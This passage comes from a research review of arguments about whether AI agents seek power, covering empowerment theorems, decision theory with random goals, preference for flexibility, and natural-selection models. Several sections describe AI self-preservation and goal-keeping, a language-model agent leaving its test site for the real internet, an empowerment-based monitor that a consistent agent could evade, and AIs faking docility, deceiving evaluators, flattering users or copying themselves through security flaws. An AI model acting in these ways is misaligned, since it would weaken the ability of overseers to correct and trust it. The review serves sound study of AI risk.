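Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an agent needs a minimum amount of empowerment to achieve different goals reliably. If an agent can achieve any of several goals on demand, and no course of events satisfies two of them, an observer can tell from the outcome which goal the agent had. They call the amount of information the observer learns goal revelation. Because a goal can affect the world only through the agent's actions, those actions must be able to carry at least that much information. An agent that can reliably achieve any of four such goals therefore needs at least 2 bits of empowerment, and an agent with a 90 percent chance of achieving either of two needs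 at least 0.53 bits.

The reverse doesn't hold. In their counterexample, a robot decides which of two sets of controls a person can use for three steps:

- The first has seven switches, and the person can flip one or none at each step. This allows 8³ = 512 different histories, or 9 bits, but none of the person's four goals can be reached.
- The second lets the person reach any one of the four goals at any step, or none. This allows only 13 histories, or 3.7 bits, but the person always succeeds.

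A robot that wanted to maximize the person's empowerment would hand over the switches.

Whether that is a mistake depends on what the person might want. If every setting of the switches is as likely to matter as anything else, the switches are valuable, and POWER would also favour them if each state had an independent random reward. If only the four goals carry rewards, the switches add nothing to POWER. The choice of sensor can affect empowerment in a similar way. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a sensor that picks out the parts of the future an agent seeks to control. With a sensor that registers only the four goals, the switches would give the person 0 bits. So even when the formula leaves out goals, whoever uses it must still decide which differences between outcomes matter.

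Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, where every outcome was a possible goal. This setting favours agreement because control over any outcome helps an agent reach some possible goal. Empowerment and the average chance of reaching a goal ranked roughly 79 percent of all pairs of states in the same order, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

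Myers and colleagues prove a result in the other direction, from control to success. They use effective empowerment, which is the information an agent's actions carry given how it actually behaves, rather than the maximum possible. For an agent that cares enough about the distant future,

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

where E is effective empowerment, J is the agent's average reward across goals on a scale from 0 to 1, and β measures how reliably the agent picks better actions over worse ones. They assume that the agent can reach every state and that its rewards are uniformly distributed, so no state is more likely to be valuable than another.

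Rearranging the formula gives a lower bound on average reward of (e/β)√E. If E is 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), the bound is 0.27 for an agent with β = 10 but only 0.027 for one with β = 100. For a given amount of empowerment, the bound is therefore weakest for the most rational agents, which are the ones that arguments about instrumental convergence usually concern.

The proof also relies on a horizon so long that, once the agent's goal is fixed, its present action no longer affects where it ends up. The action still carries information about the distant future, but only because both depend on the goal. In that limit, effective empowerment seems to measure how much the action reveals about the agent's goal more than how much control the agent has over the future.

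Neither theorem shows that an agent with a single goal would seek empowerment. Such an agent needs only one path to its goal, and its other options may be useless to it. To predict its choice, we have to add a distribution over goals, which gives us the two-door argument again, with the options counted in bits.

### An attempt to derive empowerment from AIXI

In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) try to do without such a distribution. They start from AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent that considers every computable environment and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so they use Self-AIXI, a version that learns to predict its own behaviour. They assume that the true environment is among those the agent considers.

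Their argument uses variational empowerment, an estimate that equals empowerment minus a gap. In their model, the gap measures how much the agent's predictions of its own behaviour differ from the optimal policy. As the agent learns, the gap shrinks to zero. They conclude that the agent maximizes empowerment, and that power-seeking can therefore arise from curiosity as well as from pursuing reward.

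This conclusion doesn't follow, because closing the gap makes the estimate accurate without making empowerment large. Suppose an agent gets its reward only by sitting in a cell with no exits. Once it has stayed there long enough to predict its own behaviour perfectly, the gap and its empowerment are both zero. An agent in an open hall with 10 bits of empowerment and a gap of 3 would have a much higher estimate, 7 bits, despite having learned less. Hayashi and Takahashi also say that if two regions offer the same short-term reward, an empowerment-seeking agent would choose the one that gives it more control. This is true only because they assume that the agent seeks empowerment.

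### Estimating empowerment in language-model agents

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measure effective empowerment in agents that read and write text. They train neural networks to tell an agent's real future observations from random ones, with and without knowledge of its latest action. The difference shows how much the action reveals about the future. In simple text games, where they could also calculate effective empowerment directly, their estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the directly calculated values.

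One study proposes effective empowerment as a measure of general ability, citing the theorem by Myers and colleagues and adopting its assumptions. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, agents' empowerment fell from 0.29 to 0.09 bits when they couldn't reason in writing before each move, and their performance also fell. On realistic websites, empowerment rose with reward in three of four domains, but the rank correlation between the two was only 0.39 across all 16 combinations of model and domain.

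The failures show that an agent can have control without succeeding at its task. One model scored well on empowerment partly because in 40 percent of its attempts it left the test site for the real internet, where it could take many actions but couldn't complete its task. In a customer-service test, smaller models invented invalid commands that produced a variety of error messages, and the method counted this variety as influence.

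Song and colleagues also tested whether the measure could detect an agent gaining access to more resources. They hid a username and password on a website and gave GPT-4o tasks that required logging in. It succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, while invalid attempts scored slightly below zero, which is possible only because the method is approximate. The measure thus identified when the agent gained access without needing labels. But the tasks required the agent to log in, so this isn't evidence that it wanted access for other purposes.

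A monitor based on this measure could also miss the agents that matter most. If an agent always takes the same action in a given state, an observer learns nothing new from seeing that action, and the agent's effective empowerment is zero even if the action gives it control of the whole system. Song and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their agents many different tasks, but an agent that pursued one goal of its own with complete consistency would score zero.

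## Decision theory with goals drawn at random

To predict what an agent with an unknown goal will do, we need a theory of how it chooses and a probability distribution over the goals it might have. Gallow and Tarsney both assume that the agent maximizes expected utility, and they draw its goal at random. But Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is mostly false, with some truth in it, while Tarsney argues that it has some truth but may be of little use for prediction. Most of the difference in their conclusions comes from whether they compare single plans or groups of plans, and from whether their agents can care how an outcome came about.

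### Random desires about whole worlds

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. Its desires assign a number to every "world", meaning a complete way that history could go. We know nothing about these numbers, and he represents our ignorance with a goal distribution that meets three conditions:

- Every world has the same expected value, μ.
- Each world's value is symmetric around μ, so it is as likely to be 3 above μ as 3 below.
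- The values are independent, so learning how much the agent likes one world tells us nothing about how much it likes another.

Gallow proves that under these conditions, for any two acts A and B, the agent is as likely to prefer A to B as B to A. We can see why by reflecting any set of desires around μ, so that a world worth μ + 3 becomes worth μ − 3. The reflected desires are as probable as the originals, and they reverse every preference between acts. So for each goal that favours seizing a power station over planting a garden, an equally probable goal favours planting the garden.

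The result depends on the symmetry around μ. If X, Y and Z are worth 10, 9 and 0 in an unknown order, an agent prefers X for certain to a 70/30 gamble between Y and Z in four of the six possible orders. If they are worth 10, 1 and 0, it prefers the gamble in four of the six orders. Agents that like most outcomes tend to choose the certain outcome here, and agents that like few outcomes tend to gamble. Gallow's conditions give these two kinds of agent equal weight.

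With three or more acts, some can be likelier choices than others even though every pair is evenly matched. To show this, Gallow adds the assumption that the values of all worlds come from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. The expected utility of an act A then has a standard deviation of

σ × √(Σ P(W)²)

where P(W) is the probability that A brings about world W. An act with one certain result has a standard deviation of σ. An act with several possible results has a smaller one, because its expected utility is an average, and high and low values partly cancel. To be the best of several acts, an act needs an unusually high expected utility, which is easier if its expected utility varies more.

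Gallow illustrates this with three acts that the agent chooses with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 percent. We get the same figures if the acts have one, two and four equally likely results:

| Equally likely results of the act | Standard deviation of its expected utility | Chance that it is the best act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ | 38% |
| 2 | 0.71σ | 33% |
| 4 | 0.50σ | 29% |

The agent is therefore biased towards acts that leave less to chance. The act with a certain result is also the most likely of the three to be the worst, so this bias is not a form of caution.

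Gallow also proves that the agent chooses each of n acts with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. An act has an even chance of beating any one rival, and beating one makes it no less likely to beat the next, so its chance of beating all n − 1 is at least (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹. This minimum is 25 percent with three acts, 12.5 percent with four and about 0.2 percent with ten. In a one-off decision, no act can have more than a 50 percent chance of being chosen, because it must beat every rival and has only an even chance of beating any one of them.

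### Small worlds and grand worlds

The lower bound holds only in what Gallow calls a grand-world decision, where each world specifies which act the agent performed. In a small-world decision, two acts can lead to the same world. Suppose the agent has, for each world, an act that is certain to bring it about, plus one act that might bring about any of them. In a small-world decision, no set of desires makes the uncertain act better than all the others, because the agent can always choose the act that guarantees a favourite world. But in a grand-world decision, the uncertain act could be the best choice, because the agent might prefer not to know what will happen.

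Gallow thinks arguments about superintelligence should use grand worlds. An agent that wants above all to calculate digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to turn humanity's atoms into something else, and he thinks we shouldn't assume that possibility away. He points out that Benson-Tilsen and Soares, and Turner and colleagues, start from small worlds.

The bias against chance gives little support to Bostrom's list of convergent means. An agent that enhances its own mind may be unable to foresee its later choices, so enhancement seems to leave more to chance. If the agent is very disruptive, its survival may also make the future less predictable than its destruction would.

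In a forum exchange collected in *All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies*, a reader asked whether the bias would favour eliminating other agents, since the world would then be more predictable. Gallow replied that an act can be very unlikely even if a bias, in his sense, favours it. In the paper, he adds that people would respond to an attempt to eliminate them, perhaps unpredictably, so the attempt could leave more to chance even if the world became more predictable afterwards. He compares the size of the bias to people's preference for round numbers. Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either.

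### Later choices and lasting desires

Convergent means are supposed to help an agent later, so decisions with several stages matter more. Gallow considers two kinds of agent. A resolute agent picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want to do at each later stage and chooses its first step accordingly. In one of his cases, a sophisticated agent gives up 90 paperclips to avoid learning a fact that would lead its later self to abandon the best plan. A resolute agent keeps the paperclips, learns the fact and follows the plan anyway.

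In a game that Gallow calls Take or Wait, the agent sees a different prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Suppose there are ten prizes and the agent must take the tenth if it gets that far. A resolute agent has ten plans, one for each prize, and nine of them begin with waiting. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, there is a 90 percent chance that it waits on the first day. A sophisticated agent compares the first prize with the best of the other nine, so it also has a 90 percent chance of waiting. Both agents are biased towards choices that allow more choices later, although Gallow notes that the size of the bias could differ between them in other decisions.

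A similar argument supports a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose the agent can keep its present desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. Even if the agent cares whether its desires change, there are only three possible outcomes: a with the old desires, b with the old desires, and a with the new ones. If their values come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so the agent keeps its desires two thirds of the time. If the new desires are instead equally likely to make it choose a or b, the bias against chance adds to the effect, and with normally distributed values the agent keeps its desires about 70 percent of the time.

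In this example, the agent keeps its desires because doing so leaves it with more options, as judged by those same desires. The timing problem that Southan and colleagues raise is about whether a rational agent must judge its future by its current desires. The bias also depends on the decision. For example, Gallow describes an agent that wants only to press a certain button, and pressing it changes the agent's goal.

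A bias towards later choices can even make an agent risk its life. In another of Gallow's cases, the agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. If it can play at most nine rounds, it has ten plans, from playing no rounds to playing all nine. An agent that is equally likely to follow each plan has a 90 percent chance of playing at least once and about a 50 percent chance of dying.

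The case may be unrepresentative, because its safe option ends the agent's choices, as death does. In most real situations staying safe keeps choices open, so the same bias would seem to favour safety. This supports Gallow's point that the agent is biased towards having choices and not towards survival as such. There is also no bias towards survival if we drop the grand worlds and suppose the agent cares only whether it ends up alive or dead. Half of random goals then rank death above life, and an agent with one of those goals will play.

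### Lotteries and decision trees

Tarsney starts with an agent moving through a finite decision tree, where the agent chooses at some branch points and chance determines the branch at others. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, which is a probability distribution over final outcomes. The agent's option set after taking a path contains every lottery it can still get and every mixture of those lotteries.

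Tarsney assumes less about goals than Gallow does. His goal distribution must be symmetric, like the one in the two-door example. It must give some probability to every region of possible utility functions, however small, and zero probability to an agent that values all outcomes equally. He doesn't assume that utilities are independent, or that agents that like most outcomes are as common as agents that like few.

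He then defines three strengths of convergence for a choice between two paths, each of which must hold for every goal distribution that meets his conditions. Power is weakly convergent if an agent with a random goal is at least as likely to take the more powerful path as the other, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to take it, and absolutely convergent if the agent takes it with probability 1.

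What "more powerful" means can vary too. The table gives Tarsney's four definitions, with an example of each that uses three outcomes, A, B and C:

| One path gives more power than another if its option set | Example of more power against less | Strongest convergence proved |
|---|---|---|
| contains the other's and something else (inclusion) | A choice of A or B, against A for certain | Strict |
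| surrounds the other's on every side (interiority) | Picking one outcome to get 40 percent while the others get 30 each, against an even lottery | Absolute |
| contains a copy of the other's, with outcomes swapped, and something else (permuted inclusion) | A choice of B or C, against A for certain | Weak |
| surrounds a copy of the other's (permuted interiority) | Any lottery that gives A at least 40 percent, against 60 percent B and 20 percent each for A and C | Strict |

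In the example of inclusion, the agent strictly prefers to have the choice if it likes B better than A. Otherwise the two paths are equally good and, by Tarsney's rule for ties, it picks at random. It therefore takes the more powerful path with probability 75 percent. In the example of interiority there are no ties, because every agent with any preference can move some probability towards an outcome it likes.

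Such an agent will also take risks to gain power. If its utilities are 1, 0.5 and 0, the even lottery is worth 0.5, and being able to raise the chance of the best outcome to 40 percent is worth 0.55. The agent would accept up to a 9 percent risk of the worst outcome to gain that ability.

Permuted inclusion is like the relation Turner and colleagues use in their theorems about Markov decision processes, and it guarantees only weak convergence. The example in the table favours the larger set, but Tarsney gives one that doesn't. Going up leads to a lottery with probabilities of 1/2 for A, 1/3 for B and 1/6 for C. Going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping A and B turns the upper lottery into one of the two lower ones, so going down gives more power. An agent that prefers A to B goes up and an agent that prefers B to A goes down. The two choices are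 equally likely because the extra lottery appeals only to agents that would have gone down without it.

### Survival and information as special cases

Tarsney uses the first two definitions to derive some items on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent can do nothing more, so it has only one lottery left. If a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, its option set contains the destroyed agent's. Survival then gives at least as much power as destruction, and usually more. This doesn't contradict the Russian roulette case, because Gallow's agent has no further choices once it takes the safe option, while Tarsney's surviving agent can still act.

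Free information works the same way. An agent that looks before it acts can always ignore what it sees, so looking never removes a lottery from its option set. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. Without looking, the agent has a 50 percent chance of the prize whichever door it picks, but if it looks first, it can give itself any chance from 0 to 100 percent. Every agent that cares whether it gets the prize will look, even one that wants to avoid it. This is closely related to Good's theorem (1966), by which free information never has negative value for an agent that maximizes expected utility.

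The case for resources is weaker. Gaining money, energy or computing power would give an agent options that surround its earlier option set only if it made the agent more effective at pursuing every goal, which Tarsney calls a considerable idealization. He also concedes that real choices will rarely, if ever, satisfy inclusion or interiority, because most actions close off some option that others leave open.

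### Why power has no complete ranking

Tarsney proves that, under his assumptions, no measure can rank every situation by power in a way that lets us predict which one an agent with random goals would probably choose. His proof uses a choice between two kinds of control, which we can work through with ten outcomes.

If the agent takes the path called Remove, it can eliminate one outcome, and each of the other nine then has a probability of 1/9. If it takes Boost, it can raise one outcome to a probability of 3/12, and each of the other nine then has 1/12. Consider an easily pleased agent, which gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the other nine a utility of 1, and a hard-to-please agent, which gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the others 0:

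| Agent | Remove | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased | 1 | 11/12 = 0.917 |
| Hard to please | 1/9 = 0.111 | 3/12 = 0.25 |

The easily pleased agent takes Remove because it needs only to avoid the one bad outcome. The hard-to-please agent takes Boost. A goal distribution can consist almost entirely of either kind and still be symmetric, as long as each outcome is equally likely to be the special one. A measure that ranked Remove above Boost would give the wrong prediction for a population of hard-to-please agents, one that ranked Boost higher would be wrong for easily pleased agents, and one that ranked them equal would be wrong for both.

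We can make a prediction once we know more about the distribution. If the ten utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, about 89 percent of agents take Boost. But that figure depends on the distribution we chose, and not knowing the agent's goals is no reason to choose that one. To predict which kind of power an agent will want, we may need to know how its goals arise.

### Absolute power and its price

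Tarsney thinks his results are more informative about agents that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Easily pleased and hard-to-please agents both value absolute power as highly as anything they could have. Expected utility also changes gradually as an agent's set of options grows, so near-absolute power is nearly as attractive.

How much risk an agent would take to gain power depends on what it already has. Suppose a successful attempt leads to its favourite outcome, worth 1, and a failed attempt leads to an outcome worth 0. If the agent can expect 0.5 without seeking power, it will try when the chance of success is above 50 percent. If it can already expect 0.95, it needs a chance above 95 percent. Tarsney contrasts an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power with one in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people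 can't hope for anything like it and pursuing power can mean giving up a quiet private life. In such a world, convergence may be of little use for predicting what agents will do.

An agent can also have absolute power in this sense without anyone else losing power. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers but would give way to anyone who suggested something else. Each friend can bring about any order with certainty, so each has absolute power. When agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power must at least partly reduce another's, but Tarsney leaves the conditions for this to future work.

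### One plan against many

Tarsney's option sets help explain an objection to Gallow. Commenting on a draft of the argument in *Instrumental Convergence?* (Gallow 2023), Jeremy Gillen objected to applying its result about pairs of acts to decisions with many stages. Suppose one plan consists of a million small edits to the world, and another begins with improving technology and continues with 999,999 larger edits. An agent with random goals is equally likely to prefer either plan. But for nearly every goal, the best plan might still begin with improving technology, and Gillen takes that to be what instrumental convergence means.

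Gillen is right about the distinction, and Take or Wait illustrates it. The plan of taking the first prize is as likely as not to beat the plan of waiting for the second. Waiting still has a 90 percent chance of being the right first move, because nine plans begin with it. The 50 percent ceiling applies to single plans, not to a first move that many plans share, so Gallow's result about pairs can't show that resources or technology are not convergent means. Earlier in the exchange, Gillen had described an agent that could gain technology or resources early and use them later to control the world, and predicted that most random agents would do so. Gallow replied that two biases oppose each other in such a case. More plans may begin with the power-seeking move, which favours it, but those plans may also leave more to chance, which counts against it. He said he had no idea which bias would be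 stronger.

Gillen then suggested removing both biases, so that no outcome depends on chance and the agent has the same number of moves at every stage, whatever it did before. Suppose such an agent can begin by improving technology or by making one of three small edits, so that a quarter of its plans begin with technology. If every complete history has its own independent value, as Gallow assumes, the agent chooses technology 25 percent of the time and there is no bias.

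Now suppose the agent cares only about the final state of the world. If plans that begin with technology can reach 90 of 100 final states, and all other plans together can reach only the remaining 10, an agent with random preferences among these states begins with technology 90 percent of the time. Gillen's conclusion therefore requires both a comparison of groups of plans and goals that treat many histories as equivalent, or at least similar, so that greater control over the world gives the agent more outcomes that differ in ways it cares about.

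### When agents care how they got there

Gallow's agents can value the same prize differently depending on how they came by it, while Tarsney's care only about final outcomes. Tarsney suspects that letting his agents have preferences about their own actions would rule out absolute convergence but might leave weak and strict convergence intact. Neither author works out how such preferences would affect the four definitions of power, so the reasoning in the next three paragraphs is not theirs.

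We can treat "A after going up" and "A after going down" as different outcomes, and apply Tarsney's conditions on goals to this longer list. No outcome can then follow from both paths, so neither option set can contain the other. But if one set contained the other, or a copy of it, before this change, it still contains a copy, which we get by swapping each outcome of one path with the matching outcome of the other. The pairing argument from the Markov decision theorems then shows that the agent is at least as likely to take the path with the larger set. It is strictly more likely to do so because some agents value the two paths almost equally, and the extra lotteries determine which one they choose.

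All four definitions therefore give strict convergence, and none gives absolute convergence, since an agent may simply dislike having taken the more powerful path. Permuted inclusion actually becomes stronger. In Tarsney's counterexample the extra lottery appealed only to agents that would have gone down anyway, but when the two paths lead to different worlds, it can also attract agents that would otherwise have gone up. Here are the chances that an agent takes the more powerful path if all utilities are independent and normally distributed. For permuted inclusion the figures use the counterexample, and for the rest they use the examples given earlier:

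| Definition of power | Agent cares only about outcomes | Agent also cares which path it took |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | 75% | 67% |
| Interiority | 100% | 54% |
| Permuted inclusion | 50% | 54% |
| Permuted interiority | 78% | 69% |

The fall from 100 to 54 percent is the most important change. The more powerful path in that example offers only a little extra control, and a slight dislike of the path can outweigh it. Larger gains in control are harder to outweigh. An agent choosing between absolute power over ten outcomes and one of the ten for certain takes power 95 percent of the time when it cares only about outcomes, and 91 percent when it also cares how it got there. But the second column describes an extreme case, in which how much an agent likes A after going up is unrelated to how much it likes A after going down. An agent that wanted paperclips would presumably value them about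 equally either way, so its behaviour would be closer to the first column.

Thorstad takes Gallow's work to show that nobody can get a conclusion about dangerous power-seeking from almost no assumptions about what agents want, which he sums up as "nothing from nothing". Tarsney's result about interiority derives certainty from a goal distribution that expresses ignorance, but it is not a counterexample because it also assumes that agents care only about final outcomes, which is a substantive claim about their goals. Without that assumption, the result is only a bias, and the odds can be close to even.

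## Arguments from economics and from natural selection

Many of the people who derived power-seeking from goals were writing about AI risk and building on one another's work, so a similar result from a different starting point could be stronger evidence. One candidate is a theorem about menus that an economist proved in 1979. Another is an argument from natural selection, which comes from the literature on AI risk but doesn't assume that any agent maximizes utility.

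### Choosing a menu before a meal

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers a person who chooses a menu now and a single item from it later, like a diner who books a restaurant on Monday and orders on Friday. The person can rank all the possible menus, and the ranking meets two conditions:

- A menu is at least as good as any menu we get by removing items from it.
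- If adding the items in B to menu A makes it no better, then adding B to any larger menu that includes A makes that no better either.

The second condition suits someone who will take only one item, but it fails when items are more useful together. For example, a corkscrew adds nothing to a wine glass alone, but it adds a good deal to a glass and a full bottle. To apply the theorem to resources, we therefore have to treat each item as a complete plan for using those resources.

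Kreps's theorem covers a finite set of items. It says that a ranking meets both conditions exactly when we can find a list of possible future tastes, and a number U(z, s) for each item z under each taste s, such that the person ranks every menu A by

v(A) = Σₛ max U(z, s), taking the maximum over the items z in A

To value a menu, we find the best item on it for each taste and add up the results. Here is a diner with two possible moods:

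| Menu | Best item if hungry | Best item if not very hungry | Value of menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Salad | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Curry and salad | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The longer menu is worth more than either of the others, although the diner will eat only one meal. If she were certain to be hungry, she would value the longer menu at 6, the same as curry alone.

Kreps's diner chooses *as if* she were uncertain about her future tastes, and other numbers besides those in the table also fit her choices. We get the same ranking if curry is worth 2 and salad 0 in one mood, and curry 0 and salad 1 in the other. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, points out that we can't use representations like this to separate a person's tastes from her beliefs about how likely they are. A mood with a probability of one half in which curry is worth 12 adds as much to the total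 as a mood with a probability of one quarter in which it is worth 24.

### The same formula in a Markov decision process

Average optimal value, the quantity that Turner and colleagues adjusted to define POWER, has the same form. The menu is now the set of visit distributions available from a state, and the possible tastes are the reward functions the agent might have. If there are finitely many reward functions R, each with probability p(R), the average optimal value is

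Σ p(R) × max (f · R), adding over R and taking the maximum over the available f

where f · R is the total reward that visit distribution f earns under R. If we let U(f, R) stand for p(R) × (f · R), this is Kreps's formula. With two equally likely goals in place of the two moods, the menus in the table have average optimal values of 3.5, 3 and 5. The adjustments that turn this average into POWER change the numbers but leave a sum of maxima.

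The two results have separate histories. In their related work section, Turner and colleagues mention turnpike theory, which studies optimal paths of accumulation in economics, and convergent evolution in biology, but not Kreps. Krishna and Sadowski's *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* later brought the economics even closer to Markov decision processes by extending Kreps's approach to choices over many periods. Its formulas are Bellman equations, which define optimal value in a Markov decision process. But all this work rests on the same mathematical fact, that the best item in a set can't get worse when the set grows, so the agreement between the two results doesn't make it any more likely that real agents seek power.

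Kreps also reasons in the opposite direction from Turner and colleagues, who assume the goals and work out which options are useful. He assumes that the person never minds having more options and works out which tastes would explain this.

The two cases also differ in who is uncertain. The diner doesn't know her own future tastes, whereas an agent in a Markov decision process knows its reward function and only the observer doesn't. An AI that expected its goals to change, and wanted to serve whatever goals it came to have, would share the diner's reason for keeping options open. But Omohundro's agent is nearly the opposite, because it protects its present goal from change.

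Later economists dropped the assumption that more options are never worse. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, allow for people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves by limiting their options. A dieter may choose a restaurant that doesn't serve cake. Suppose she values salad at 4 and cake at 1, but the temptation of having cake on the menu reduces the value of her meal by 2. The menu with only salad is worth 4 to her, and the menu with both is worth 2. Gallow's sophisticated agent commits itself for a similar reason when it gives up 90 paperclips so that its later self won't abandon a plan.

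### How selection could favour power

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI systems will come to preserve themselves and seek power because systems that do so will spread. The argument uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three, since developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that succeed.

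The Price equation describes how the average value of a trait z changes from one generation to the next. As Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it, the change is the sum of two terms:

change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average change in z between parents and successors

Here f is the number of successors a system leaves, and f̄ is the population's average. The covariance, Cov, is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term gives more weight to parents with more successors.

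Suppose half of all AI systems are hard to switch off, and each of these leaves 1.2 times as many copies as each of the others. If copying is perfect, the second term is zero and the first is 0.6/1.1 − 0.5, or about 0.045. The share of systems that are hard to switch off rises from 50 to 54.5 percent in one generation, and to 86 percent after ten. The calculation uses no utility function or goal distribution. Hendrycks notes that AIs, like lions and liver flukes, "need not intend to maximize their fitness".

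This works well for survival, because a system that people deactivate early will usually leave fewer successors. For power, Hendrycks needs the further premise that an agent with more influence and resources will be better at accomplishing its creator's goals, so people will adopt it more widely. This is a version of Goal Realization, the claim that influence and resources help with a wide range of goals. He also expects an AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" to outperform one that must never break the law, because it has more options. This is Tarsney's inclusion relation, in which one option set contains everything in another and more. The selection argument therefore doesn't require utility maximization, but its case for power still relies on the usefulness of resources and options.

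### Wolves or dogs?

Lewontin's conditions don't tell us which traits will spread. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out that dog breeding also meets them. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and people often kill dogs that attack them, or at least stop them from breeding. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, but expects the selfishness that comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces. They consider today's AI systems domesticated because people decide which ones to develop and release. (They add that domesticated doesn't mean safe, since an army could breed AI systems to kill.)

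People can affect either term of the Price equation, by refusing to copy systems that are hard to switch off or by removing the trait from their successors. In the example above, if engineers removed the trait from 10 percent of each generation's copies, its share would fall from 50 to 49 percent in the first generation and eventually settle at 40 percent. To eliminate it, they would have to remove it from more than a sixth of each generation's copies. Even a small advantage can therefore keep a harmful trait in the population unless people remove it often enough.

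Hendrycks expects competition to weaken this control, as companies and armies adopt whatever works best and reduce oversight to keep up with their rivals. He allows that unprecedented global coordination could prevent this. Boudry and Friederich reply that flying and nuclear power became safer in competitive industries, with help from regulation. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing, for example, contributed to its bankruptcy. They acknowledge that AI has a much wider range of uses than either technology and is harder to understand. The comparison with airlines seems most reassuring for failures that customers can see, and an AI's flaws may be easier to hide than a plane crash.

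This makes deception important to the argument. Boudry and Friederich consider an AI that fakes docility to get through selection, and reply that such an AI must already be selfish, so the argument threatens to become circular. Their reply applies to scheming AIs, but selection can also favour deception in AIs that have no selfish motive. Harris proves that if an AI's reproduction depends on the sum of its real usefulness and its ability to deceive human evaluators, selection will increase both. An AI that makes its work look better than it is could leave more successors even if it has no interest in doing so. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement.

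In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry disputes that deployed systems are under this kind of selection. He argues that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether it succeeds. This seems too strong. If a model's flattery wins customers, its developer has a reason to keep the model and build the next one along similar lines, which is enough for selection even though the model gains nothing from it.

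Harris's model also challenges the selection argument by showing that fitness need not rise when AIs design their own successors. A successful AI might design poor successors, and those might design worse ones. Long-run success depends on the growth of the whole lineage. For example, a lineage whose members alternately leave four successors and one grows by a factor of 2 per generation on average, so it is eventually outnumbered by a lineage whose members always leave 2.2. Harris recovers the expected rise in fitness by assuming that fitness has an upper limit and that every AI has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself. Inheritance is therefore a substantive assumption for AIs that redesign themselves.

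The two sides agree that it would be risky for AIs to escape human control. Boudry and Friederich think that AIs reproducing and competing without supervision could become selfish and pose a grave danger. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, likewise distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders judge complex systems by their behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. It also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or by exploiting security flaws. The three authors don't yet regard this copying as evolution, but they think it could lead to an ecosystem scenario.

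### When selection favours helping people

Selection can also produce the opposite of a power-seeking AI. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI systems for being useful, which makes them submissive or sycophantic and gives them no desire to dominate. Hendrycks also lists being useful, and merely appearing useful, among the traits he expects to spread. Both accounts predict AIs that please their users, but they differ on whether those AIs will also seek power.

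Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, show that selection can favour helping people even when helping slows an AI's reproduction. AIs of one lineage share software and hardware, so a single failure can hit them all. If people restore mainly the AIs that have helped them, helpfulness works like insurance. To illustrate, suppose such a failure occurs in one generation out of ten:

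| Lineage | Copies per AI in a normal generation | Copies per AI in a failure | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves only itself | 2 | 0.1 | 1.48 |
| Helps people | 1.8 | 1 | 1.70 |

The selfish lineage leaves more copies in an average generation, 1.81 compared with 1.72. But growth compounds, so one very bad generation can undo many good ones, and the helpful lineage eventually dominates. If the selfish AIs could repair themselves and also leave one copy each after a failure, their growth would rise to 1.87 and the advantage of helping would disappear.

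Lo and Zhao find that AIs' incentive to help people depends on people being able to tell which AIs helped them, and on AIs continuing to need people. Both conditions can erode, because AIs may learn to restore themselves and people may stop paying to evaluate AIs if everyone shares the benefits. Harsher punishment for bad behaviour isn't a reliable remedy, because when evaluation is imperfect, it can favour AIs that evade control or only appear to comply. Even when selection favours some helpfulness, AIs may not help enough for people to survive.

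### What spreads and what an agent has reason to do

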